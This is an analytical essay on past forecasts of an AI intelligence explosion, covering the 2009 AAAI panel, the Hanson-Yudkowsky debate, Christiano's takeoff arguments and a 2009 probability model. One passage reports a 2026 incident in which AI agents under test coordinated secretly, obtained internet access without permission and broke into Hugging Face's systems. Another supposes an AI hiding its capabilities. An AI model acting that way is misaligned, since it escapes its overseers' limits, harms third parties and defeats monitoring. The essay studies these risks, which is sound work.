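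Most of the interim report concerns nearer-term problems. The short-term subgroup recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and on the transfer of control between people and automated systems. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. The subgroup on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, and what might follow from machines that appear to have feelings. The New York Times covered the panel in July, before the interim report appeared, and opened its article with scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control.

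### A verdict without its reasons

One advantage of the panel was that its members, unlike most futurists, had built AI systems and knew how they failed. They could also question one another over several months, and at least one said the meeting had changed his thinking. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone in very optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who found the prospect of such machines unnerving, were far off in their predictions. He came out wanting to speak up more, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect.

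But readers cannot check the panel's conclusion about the explosion, because Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities, dates or argument. The phrase "low likelihood" is as easy to misread as Muehlhauser and Salamon's "substantial" chance. The panel may have meant that an explosion was unlikely within 20 years, which can be tested in 2029, or that it was unlikely ever to happen, which nobody can show to be right.

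The word "overall" also leaves unclear how far the members disagreed. Five of them, or none, might have thought an explosion quite likely. In slides for a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed among the study's findings that the field needed to look at "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about dystopian or utopian futures. An anonymous survey would have recorded the spread of opinion. Oren Etzioni, another panel member, used one in March 2016, when AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows (MIT Technology Review, 2016).

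The closest the interim report comes to giving a reason is its remark that AI had progressed gracefully and somewhat disappointingly. Slow progress is fair evidence that human-level AI was not about to arrive, but it is weak evidence about what would follow if it did, as are other trends set by human researchers.

Six years later, two members of the panel gave a more technical reason. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Dietterich (2015) gives the details in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. Virtually all interesting problems of inference, such as finding the best strategy in a game or working out the structure of a molecule, belong to a class called NP-hard. As far as anyone knows,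 the work needed for an exact solution to such a problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. If each extra element doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more elements, since two to the tenth power is 1,024. More computing power alone would therefore add very little to what each generation of machines could do.

Tom Dietterich concluded that an explosion would need a repeated sequence of four steps:

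1. A system runs experiments on the world, because reasoning alone rarely produces new scientific knowledge.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that let it avoid the exponential cost.
3. It designs new computing devices and algorithms that use these discoveries.
4. It gives the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Dietterich considered the first and third steps feasible, and knew of no system that had done the fourth. The objection from complexity applies to the second step, since the explosion would stop if the machines ran out of shortcuts. He did not claim that they would. He observed that few computer scientists would say their own research had reached its limits, and said that with enough repetition "we cannot rule out the possibility" of an explosion.

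The complexity argument is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, not a proof. It also applies to people, who face the same hard problems and still make progress by accepting approximate answers and exploiting regularities. To start an explosion, a machine would have to keep finding useful shortcuts faster than human researchers do, but it would not have to solve NP-hard problems exactly. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and that self-design might still produce significant jumps in ability. If formal work was still missing in 2015, the panel cannot have had it in 2009, and its scepticism must have rested largely on professional intuition.

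### The critics and the missing final report

The first published criticism of the panel was Wallach and Allen's *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, from July 2009. They pointed out that nobody had attended from the machine ethics community, which studies how to build machines that make moral decisions, even though the panel had reviewed work of this kind. The 25 members also did not include Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so the panel judged the case for an explosion without any of its best-known advocates. Horvitz and Selman described the members as computer scientists, but Good's argument also depends on how quickly research becomes harder, which economists study.

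In their 2012 volume, Eden and colleagues reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), with comments by Vinge and the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel. Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the "not so distant future", and mentioned deep learning, in which layers of simple processing units learn from data, as a promising approach inspired by neuroscience. He warned that dismissing human-level machine intelligence might prove a "historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel was right about the importance of deep learning, but his comment was mostly about whether human-level AI would arrive, and he gave no argument that an intelligence explosion would follow.

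Vinge was friendlier. He agreed with the panel that AI research was only one part of a very large human undertaking, and that better tools for collaboration were important. He thought these tools and continued discussion were the most important means of securing a good outcome. He did not answer the panel's scepticism directly, but wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the work over time, mostly for happy reasons.

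The New York Times had reported that a report would appear later in 2009. The 2012 reprint still stated that the final report "has not yet been issued", and AAAI's page on the panel, which has a 2026 copyright notice, offers only the chairs' report and the slides from the Pasadena briefing. When Horvitz looked back on the panel in 2024, he cited that page and no final report, so it seems that none ever appeared. The few paragraphs in the interim report are thus the panel's whole published assessment of the intelligence explosion, and the panel did not publish the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" that it wanted to share with the public.

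### What its members thought later

The panel led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which brings experts together every five years to assess the field. In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host the study. Several of the panel's members have helped to run it. Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, list Peter Stone as the past chair of its standing committee and Sheila McIlraith as the chair-elect.

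In *Reflections and Framing*, his outline for the new study, Horvitz (2014) treated the matter as more open than the interim report had. He asked whether a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion was possible, how it might come about, and what research would clarify the risk. He wrote that studies could calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or could suggest ways to make them less likely. He also listed as a topic for study the danger that premature anxiety might slow or stop valuable AI research. According to GeekWire's summary, the study's first report, in 2016, was again reassuring about a robot uprising, at least for the next 15 years. That time limit makes the statement easier to test than anything the 2009 panel wrote about the explosion.

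Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, presented their list of safety research problems as a natural continuation of the panel and similar projects. More than 8,000 people had signed an open letter supporting those priorities.

Selman described the largest shift in opinion. According to his slides, the general feeling in 2009 was that developments in AI required careful study but no urgent action. About five years later he reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed perceptual input would come from elsewhere, and even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, "drove around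 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could use many of those older methods.

Deep learning had made much of the difference, and Selman admitted that the field had not predicted it. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had meanwhile given up on them. This casts doubt on the panel's method, because experts who misjudge which technique in their own field will work over the next five years have little basis for saying what machines will be able to do in 30. The failure does not support Kurzweil's dates, though, and Selman did not say that most researchers now expected an explosion. He also gave no count of opinions, so "a good fraction" is as hard to interpret as "overall".

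In 2009 Horvitz passed on the advice to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely. In September 2026 he and McIlraith, another member of the panel, co-authored a paper with a very different assessment. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), 22 authors in all, concluded that an intelligence explosion is possible. They based their case partly on how fast AI systems were taking over the work of AI research, though they called the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They urged governments to make preparation an urgent priority.

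The two documents define an intelligence explosion slightly differently. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on a version that comes from better software without new hardware. Some panellists had asked for this kind of distinction in 2009. Their definition also makes the hypothesis easier to investigate, because it is easier to measure how fast AI improves than to decide whether a computer has designed one "more intelligent" than itself.

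The newer paper also does not prove the older verdict wrong. An intelligence explosion can be possible but unlikely, and Chan and colleagues state that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start one. Someone who put the chance at 3 per cent in 2009 and at 30 per cent in 2026 could have been reasonable both times, because in 2009 no AI system could do a useful share of AI research. Two of the panel's 25 members signed the newer paper, which is little evidence of what the rest think. Its 22 authors had agreed on a common text, and some of them work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research and have a commercial interest in how people see its prospects.

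An incident in July 2026 challenged the panel's scepticism about losing control more directly. In 2015 Dietterich had thought it easy in practice to limit a new system's resources, because engineers do this every day when they test devices. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that limits on a system's resources can fail in an ordinary test. It was not an intelligence explosion, because the agents did not build more capable successors, and it fell far short of the catastrophes in the films that had worried AAAI.

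## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Unlike the AAAI panel, they published their reasons and answered each other's objections. The institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

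### The claim in dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one project could go from roughly human ability to dominance over the rest of the world within weeks or less. Near the start of the debate, Hanson described a single hand-coded AI changing "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. In his closing summary, he described the change as happening "within roughly a week". Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the two positions when the debate was published as a book, described Yudkowsky's scenario as taking "perhaps weeks or even hours".

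Hanson also expected machine intelligence to change the world quickly. He and Yudkowsky agreed that it would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Based on past economic transitions, Hanson expected the next one to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. But he expected many people and firms to share in this growth, so the debate was as much about whether one project could leave everyone else behind as about how fast change would come.

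Yudkowsky was less specific about timing than Hanson's summary suggested. Hanson guessed that the AI's capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which would mean doubling about every three hours if it happened in a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He expected the AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it developed molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. He thought the rapid phase would probably seem fast to people, but said his core argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

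### Yudkowsky's inside view

Yudkowsky took an inside view, which means forecasting from the causes at work in the case itself. In a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), written for Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He therefore claimed to draw only loose, qualitative conclusions in the debate.

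Yudkowsky began with what he called optimisation, the ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection does this slowly, and human engineers do it much faster. In both cases the search process stays almost the same while its products improve. Genes rarely change how natural selection works, though the evolution of sex did. Scientists build on earlier science, but they still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the search process as well as its products.

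Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed c, the distance covered is x = ct, which grows linearly. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then dx/dt = kx, and the distance grows exponentially. Human science already accelerates although the human brain stays the same, so he expected much steeper growth once discoveries also improved the mind making them.

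Yudkowsky did not think that every self-improving program would set off an intelligence explosion. He thought programs below some threshold of ability would improve little, and gave the example of a compiler, which translates other programs into machine code and can make them run faster. An engineer can run a compiler on its own code. The new version will run faster, but it will have no new methods for speeding up programs, so repeating the process will gain little. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to understand and redesign all of its own thinking would be above the threshold, and that a less capable one might be too.

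Yudkowsky doubted that improvements would get harder to find as fast as the AI got better at finding them. He argued that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line and had produced human intelligence without needing exponentially more time for each step. He also saw no reason for returns to fall sharply just above the human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Scientists spend much of their time on bad ideas and distractions, and he guessed that correcting this alone could speed up their thinking at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a good reply, because visible flaws show that a better mind is possible but give little indication of how much work it would take to design one.

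Yudkowsky also thought that one small project might succeed alone, because he believed that intelligence depends mostly on a mind's architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and computation than a human brain. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and it could later learn from the large amount of information already in electronic form. If so, a team that found the right ideas would not need the resources of a large economy.

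### Hanson's outside view

Hanson took an outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases. He described an imaginary company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them further, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

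The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long lead in a technology that transformed the economy, and it was using its tools to improve its tools. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

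Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Its lead will tend to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if earlier wins make later ones easier. It will tend to be smaller if competitors share technical standards, can copy one another, or buy from one another, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had become easier to copy.

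Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added one he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A computer mouse makes an engineer somewhat more productive but doesn't change the engineer's brain. Engelbart's failure to take over the world is therefore good evidence against explosive growth from ordinary tools, but much weaker evidence about a tool that can replace the engineer.

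Hanson's wider objection was that anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, ignore everything else, and derive growth that accelerates to infinity. In real economies, dozens of factors affect one another, many of them slowing growth, and the result is usually steady exponential growth with rare jumps. To cause an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop inside one AI project would have to be much stronger than all the forces working against it.

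### Which past cases count

Much of the debate was about how to forecast an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When the behaviour of every part is precisely known, as with a moon rocket, engineers can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. When there are many similar past cases and people tend to be too optimistic, as when estimating how long a building project will take, those cases are a more reliable guide than a detailed plan. But when the underlying causes change, he thought past cases are an unreliable guide too, and the best anyone can do is reason about the new causes and accept only conclusions that the evidence strongly favours. He called this approach the "weak inside view".

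Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. If minds running a million times faster than human engineers took over the work, he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed, no matter how long the old trend had lasted.

Hanson denied that he was relying on superficial resemblances. He argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that its purpose determines which ones it can safely ignore. Someone who wants to know how hard a hammer is to carry should compare it with objects of similar weight and volume, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall should look at its texture and colour. He thought that research on economic growth offered suitable concepts for machine intelligence because thousands of researchers had tested them on other systems over decades. Yudkowsky had developed his own concepts, which few other people had used.

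Yudkowsky objected to Hanson grouping self-improving AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which Hanson saw as the same kind of transition because growth sped up suddenly each time. Yudkowsky wrote that to put AI in this group "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He thought only the origin of life was comparable in size, and that even it was too different to extrapolate from. He also found it implausible that the economy would double every month whatever the next big innovation turned out to be. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring the doubling time down to about seven years, while self-improving AI could make it far shorter than a month. Hanson replied that he had made an overall estimate, without assuming which innovation would come next. This makes the estimate consistent, but less useful to someone who wants to know the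 effects of self-improving AI in particular.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of discovery matter most, writing and science should have caused the biggest jumps in growth since the first humans. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did not help farming much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a larger economy to support them. The test counts only somewhat against Yudkowsky, since Hanson acknowledged that the causes of the transitions to farming and industry have long been "hotly disputed".

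An idea that nobody has tested on other cases can give people reason to take a possibility seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting when or how fast something will happen. Yudkowsky accepted this limit when he said that his view could support "things should speed up here" but not a claim that some doubling time would halve. A takeover within a week is the kind of numerical claim he had ruled out, but he offered a separate argument for it. A processor running at two gigahertz performs about 10^15 operations in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he thought it would be a coincidence if an explosion fell within this narrow range. This argument gives a reason to doubt that machines will keep to a human timetable, but it doesn't favor a week over a year.

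Hanson's concepts had passed more tests, but only in economies where people did the inventing. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of transitions would not continue roughly as before, which is a large concession. A writer on Econlib, an economics blog, was more sceptical than either Hanson or Yudkowsky. The writer agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would come gradually and in many places if it came at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible.

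### Chimpanzees and humans

The step from apes to humans shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two imaginary observers who have never seen intelligence discuss what early humans might do. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with humans and separated from them only a few million years ago, should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas and should take part in any economy that humans build. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could ever give back is worth.

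For Yudkowsky, the example showed that a small change to a brain can make an enormous difference to what its owner can do, and that the winners need not share their gains. The believer in his dialogue can't say why the difference is so large, but suggests that learning may compound during childhood, or that a mind lacking one crucial part may not work properly at all. When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky answered that it was one, and that if it "proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

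Hanson thought chimpanzees had fallen behind humans because of a barrier to copying. Useful genes rarely pass from one species to another, so the changes that improved human brains could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which limits how far the first inventor gets ahead. He asked what barrier would stop AI innovations from spreading too. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install a better algorithm for the brain's cortex. That explains why people might fall behind machines, but not why one AI project would leave the others behind, since a rival project could run a copied program. Yudkowsky thought AIs were unlikely to develop an economy in which they traded such improvements.

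Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, questioned whether individual intelligence explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and apparently beat them at some video games. Humans stand out because they learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate within groups. On this account, people took over the world by accumulating knowledge across many minds, which is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than to the idea of a single brilliant machine. But an AI trained on human writing would start with much of this knowledge, and copies of it could share what they learned. So Vinding's point weakens the analogy but doesn't show that an AI would have to repeat the slow human process.

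### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued for gradual change without relying on the economic record Hanson had used. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. This weaker system would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the stronger one would. A project that then made the next advance would face rivals who already had powerful AI.

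Christiano also turned his view into a forecast, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes in its account of his later debate with Yudkowsky. He predicted that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. For this to happen, growth would have to rise from just under 3 per cent a year to about 19 per cent, and stay there for four years, before it reached 100 per cent. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so he was far less confident than Hanson had been in 2008, though they were forecasting slightly different things.

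A gradual takeoff in this sense could still be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in the model is continuous, but governments would have little time to react.

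Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would give any warning. Regulators might delay self-driving cars and other useful products for years while AI research continued, and an AI that wanted to avoid attention might hide how capable it was. He also thought that some technologies, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful half-finished version. The first two points are objections to using economic output as the measure, since progress could be smooth inside the laboratories and never show up in the growth figures. Only the nuclear comparison challenges Christiano's claim that a weaker version comes first.

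They returned to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced mathematics and spaceships. The seven million years that separate chimpanzees from humans are a very small part of animal evolution. If animal evolution took 500 million years, the same fraction of AI's history since the mid-1950s would be about one year. By this very rough comparison, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level too quickly for Christiano's four-year doubling to come first.

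Christiano admitted that the example was awkward for him, but said that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so simple changes could still bring large gains. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and will make any easy improvement as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky partly granted the point, but replied that human brains had evolved for tasks such as chipping flint and had turned out general enough to design nuclear plants. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten concluded that the analogy should be given little weight. Christiano's explanation is also stronger when applied to AI research itself, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate it and are unlikely to overlook an easy gain.

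On self-improvement, he answered that an AI that is mediocre at it will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre AI would already speed up research in many places, so the better one would arrive in a world that was already more advanced. His argument makes a sudden lead less likely but does not rule out runaway growth, which he also expected.

### How the 2008 expectations have fared

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how developers would build the most capable AI systems of the following years. In 2008 Hanson listed two routes that he thought they both considered feasible: writing the program by hand, and copying a human brain in software. He expected brain copies to come first, in about two to six decades. The earliest of those dates is still two years away, but machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation, so he was probably wrong about the order.

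Yudkowsky's emphasis on designs that need little data and computing power has also fared badly so far. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) as its predecessor GPT-2 and was trained on a vast quantity of text. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his position against Hanson had implied. Someone may yet design the kind of economical mind he claimed was possible. But a small team with a clever idea has found it hard to compete with companies that can afford enormous data centres, and the need for such hardware makes a secret takeover by one small project less plausible than it seemed in 2008.

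Yudkowsky was right that learning ability would matter more than stored facts. He had dismissed Cyc, a long-running project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, while Hanson defended it in a post titled *I Heart Cyc*. Modern language models learn their facts from text, using general methods that work on many subjects.

Hanson's predictions about competition have held up better than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies build broadly comparable systems, and new techniques have spread between them. No project has gained a large enough lead to ignore the rest of the economy. But people have directed most of the research during this period, and they publish papers, change employers and copy what works. The record so far doesn't show whether ideas would leak as quickly from a company whose AI did most of its research in-house.

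Progress on particular tasks has been uneven. Christiano often points out that chess programs improved steadily over decades, while Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, which was a sudden advance on earlier Go programs. People designed all of these programs, so they don't test what happens when an AI improves itself.

Later judgements have not settled the matter either. The writer Liron Shapira took up the old debate with Hanson in July 2024, and gave his own probability of an AI catastrophe as about 50 per cent and Hanson's as under 1 per cent (Shapira 2024, *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*). These figures are not updates of the 2008 ones, because a catastrophe could happen without one project taking over the world in a week. Both *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and Chan and colleagues have since taken the possibility of an explosion seriously. But Chan and colleagues' definition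 does not require a single project or a takeover, so Hanson could accept it without giving up his main claim.

Nobody has yet tested whether an AI that can do all of AI research would get far ahead of its rivals within weeks. Christiano's forecast is also unresolved, because world output has not doubled within any four-year period, let alone within one year.

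## The Uncertain Future, a probability model from 2009

A few months before Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, a small team at the Singularity Institute was building a web application called The Uncertain Future. It asked users for probabilities about computing, neuroscience, war and other matters, and combined the answers into a curve showing the probability of human-level AI by each year up to 2070. The code's project page, *Uncertain Future*, lists seven developers and dates most of their work to the summer of 2008. Rayhawk, Salamon and three others presented the application in July 2009, and the institute announced its release that December.

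The application gave a date for human-level AI but did not address whether an intelligence explosion would follow. It therefore covered only the first of the claims that Muehlhauser and Salamon later separated.

### From one story to a range of dates

Researchers had made serious forecasts of single factors, such as the cost of computing power or the progress of chess programs. Rayhawk and colleagues wanted one model that covered all the main factors, how they affected one another, and how uncertain each was. They pointed out that Kurzweil had given dates for the arrival of AI without saying how probable those dates were.

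Users of The Uncertain Future had to enter a probability distribution for each factor, even if they thought one outcome was by far the most likely. Rayhawk and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that many users found their main scenario was less than 50% likely once the application had combined the probabilities of its parts.

They also hoped that separate questions would make disagreements more productive. A user who knew nothing about nuclear war could adopt an expert's estimate of that risk and focus on the questions they understood better. Two users who disagreed about when AI would arrive could compare their answers to see whether they differed over computer chips or neuroscience, for example.

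### What the application asked

The developers defined human-level AI as AI with broadly human abilities to solve problems, make plans, communicate and pursue complex goals. It could be worse than people at some tasks, and it did not have to be conscious or have a sense of humour. They considered two ways engineers might build it: copying the human brain in software without fully understanding how it works, an approach the developers called neuromorphic AI, or designing an AI without copying the brain.

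| Question | What the user entered |
|---|---|
| 1. Is human-level AI possible in principle on non-biological hardware? | A single probability |
| 2. When will Moore's law level off? | A distribution of years |
| 3. How much computing power does it take to simulate a brain? | A distribution of operations per second |
| 4. How much money will the best-funded brain-copying project have? | A distribution of dollar amounts |
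| 5. When will neuroscientists know enough to copy a brain? | A distribution of years |
| 6. When will human-level AI of the other kind arrive? | A distribution of years |
| 7. How likely is a nuclear war that sets AI back by decades? | Yearly risks for 2010 and 2070 |
| 8. How likely is another disaster on that scale? | Yearly risks for 2010 and 2070 |
| 9. How much will enhancing human intelligence speed up research? | Answers to five smaller questions |

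Many of the questions came with short statements by well-known people, and users could load a matching estimate with one click. Few of these people had given a probability, so the developers usually chose the number themselves and labelled it as their own interpretation. For the first question, they assigned 90 per cent to Stephen Hawking and 5 per cent to the philosopher John Searle.

Searle's figure is hard to justify. He had argued that running a program is never enough to produce thinking, but the developers' definition required only that a machine perform as well as a person, so a program could meet it without thinking in Searle's sense.

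The developers also made at least one questionable conversion from a century-long forecast to a yearly risk. They reported that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of human extinction this century at 50 per cent, and they turned this into a central estimate of 0.5 per cent a year. But a constant risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to only about 39 per cent over a hundred years, because extinction can happen in a given year only if it has not happened already. Reaching 50 per cent would take a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent.

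The Uncertain Future warned users about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, and urged them to make their own estimates instead of adjusting the defaults. Yet the buttons placed other people's numbers next to almost every question. Showing those numbers only after users had answered would have reduced the problem, but would have been less helpful to users who knew nothing about the subject.

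### Log-normal distributions

For most of the questions, the developers used a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. This suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand, because an estimate ten times too high counts as the same size of error as one ten times too low. A log-normal distribution also arises when many independent factors are multiplied together, just as an ordinary bell curve arises when they are added.

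A log-normal distribution needs a zero point, below which no value is possible. For dates, the developers chose 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. Their curve for Nick Bostrom had a median of 100 years after 1950, and about two-thirds of its probability lay between 2013 and 2108. The later half of that range is longer than the earlier half, which makes sense for a technology that might take much longer than expected. (Bostrom's remark had been about superintelligence, but the developers used it for human-level AI.)

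The curve also put about an eighth of its probability on years before 2009, which had already passed without human-level AI. A careful forecaster would remove that part and scale up the rest, which would lower the chance of human-level AI by 2033 from 34 to 25 per cent.

The choice to measure time from 1950, which most users would never think about, could matter even more. In 2002 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. If a forecaster treats these two figures as equally extreme and measures from 2002, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 50 years, or 2052. If the forecaster measures from 1950, the same two dates are 57 and 552 years away, and the midpoint is about 177 years, or 2127, which is 75 years later. The developers gave McCarthy a median of about 2150.

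### Computing power and money

The developers explained their calculations in a set of mathematical notes. The note *A5 Math* covers brain copying, which needed three things to be true: human-level AI had to be possible in principle, the best-funded project had to have enough computing power, and neuroscientists had to know enough about the brain. The application multiplied the three probabilities for each year:

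P(brain copied by year T) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware by T) × P(enough knowledge by T).

The hardware probability depended on how much computing power a brain simulation needs, how much money a project has, and how much computing power a dollar buys. Dividing the computing power needed by the money available gives the amount each dollar must buy, and the project has enough hardware once hardware is cheap enough to meet that threshold.

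Estimates of the computing power needed varied widely. Kurzweil thought 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain's functions. Bostrom calculated that it would take about 2 × 10^19 to simulate a whole brain in as much detail as the Blue Brain project, which modelled a small piece of brain tissue neuron by neuron. The developers' central figures for the two men differ by a factor of about 63,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as it had since at least 1960 according to the application, hardware would take about 24 years to close that gap.

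Money mattered less than assumptions about the brain. The help page *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* suggested computer budgets ranging from $1 million, for a project that funders mostly ignored, to $500 million, for one on the scale of the Human Genome Project. It suggested about $30 million for a project backed by a wealthy individual. Raising the budget from $30 million to $500 million would lower the threshold by a factor of about 17, which is equivalent to only about six years of hardware progress.

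Predictions of when Moore's law would end differed. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that chips would reach a fundamental limit in 10 to 20 years, while Pat Gelsinger of Intel predicted in 2008 that progress would continue through 2029. If doubling every 18 months stopped in 2029 instead of 2015, a dollar would eventually buy more than 600 times as much computing power. For someone who accepts Bostrom's figure for the brain, that difference could determine whether brain simulation ever becomes affordable.

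The developers assumed that the best-funded project's budget was unknown but stayed the same from 2010 to 2070. Investors tend to spend more when a technology starts to look promising, so assuming a fixed budget could make the forecast date too late.

### A Bayes net that runs through time

Rayhawk and colleagues described the model behind the application as a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain things connected by arrows, where an arrow means that the first thing affects the probability of the second. The forecaster only has to specify how each thing depends on those with arrows leading directly to it, and a computer then calculates the probabilities for the whole diagram.

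In a continuous-time version, conditions can change at any moment. In 2030 neuroscience might be too primitive to copy a brain, but by 2040 it might be advanced enough, which would raise the probability of human-level AI. The developers compared this to gods who roll dice throughout history, using dice the user has weighted. The application calculated the distribution of outcomes across all possible histories rather than showing a single history.

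Users could change the weights in the diagram but not the arrows, which the developers had fixed. Someone who thought governments would restrict AI research had no separate place to enter that belief. They could treat it as a kind of disaster, since the eighth question mentioned a world government that restricts technology, but they had nowhere to enter a mild regulation that delayed AI by five years.

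The second route to human-level AI was AI that did not copy the brain. Users chose a distribution of dates for it directly, without dividing the route into parts. According to *A6 Math*, the application then calculated the chance that at least one route had succeeded by adding the two probabilities and subtracting their product, which avoids double-counting futures in which both succeed. If each route has a 40 per cent chance, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.16, or 64 per cent.

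This turned out to be a serious weakness, since machine learning, which belongs to the second route, has progressed much faster than brain copying. Machine learning depends heavily on computing power and money, but the application used its questions about hardware and funding only for brain copying. A user who correctly predicted the growth in AI companies' budgets would still have had to guess its effect on the date without the application's help.

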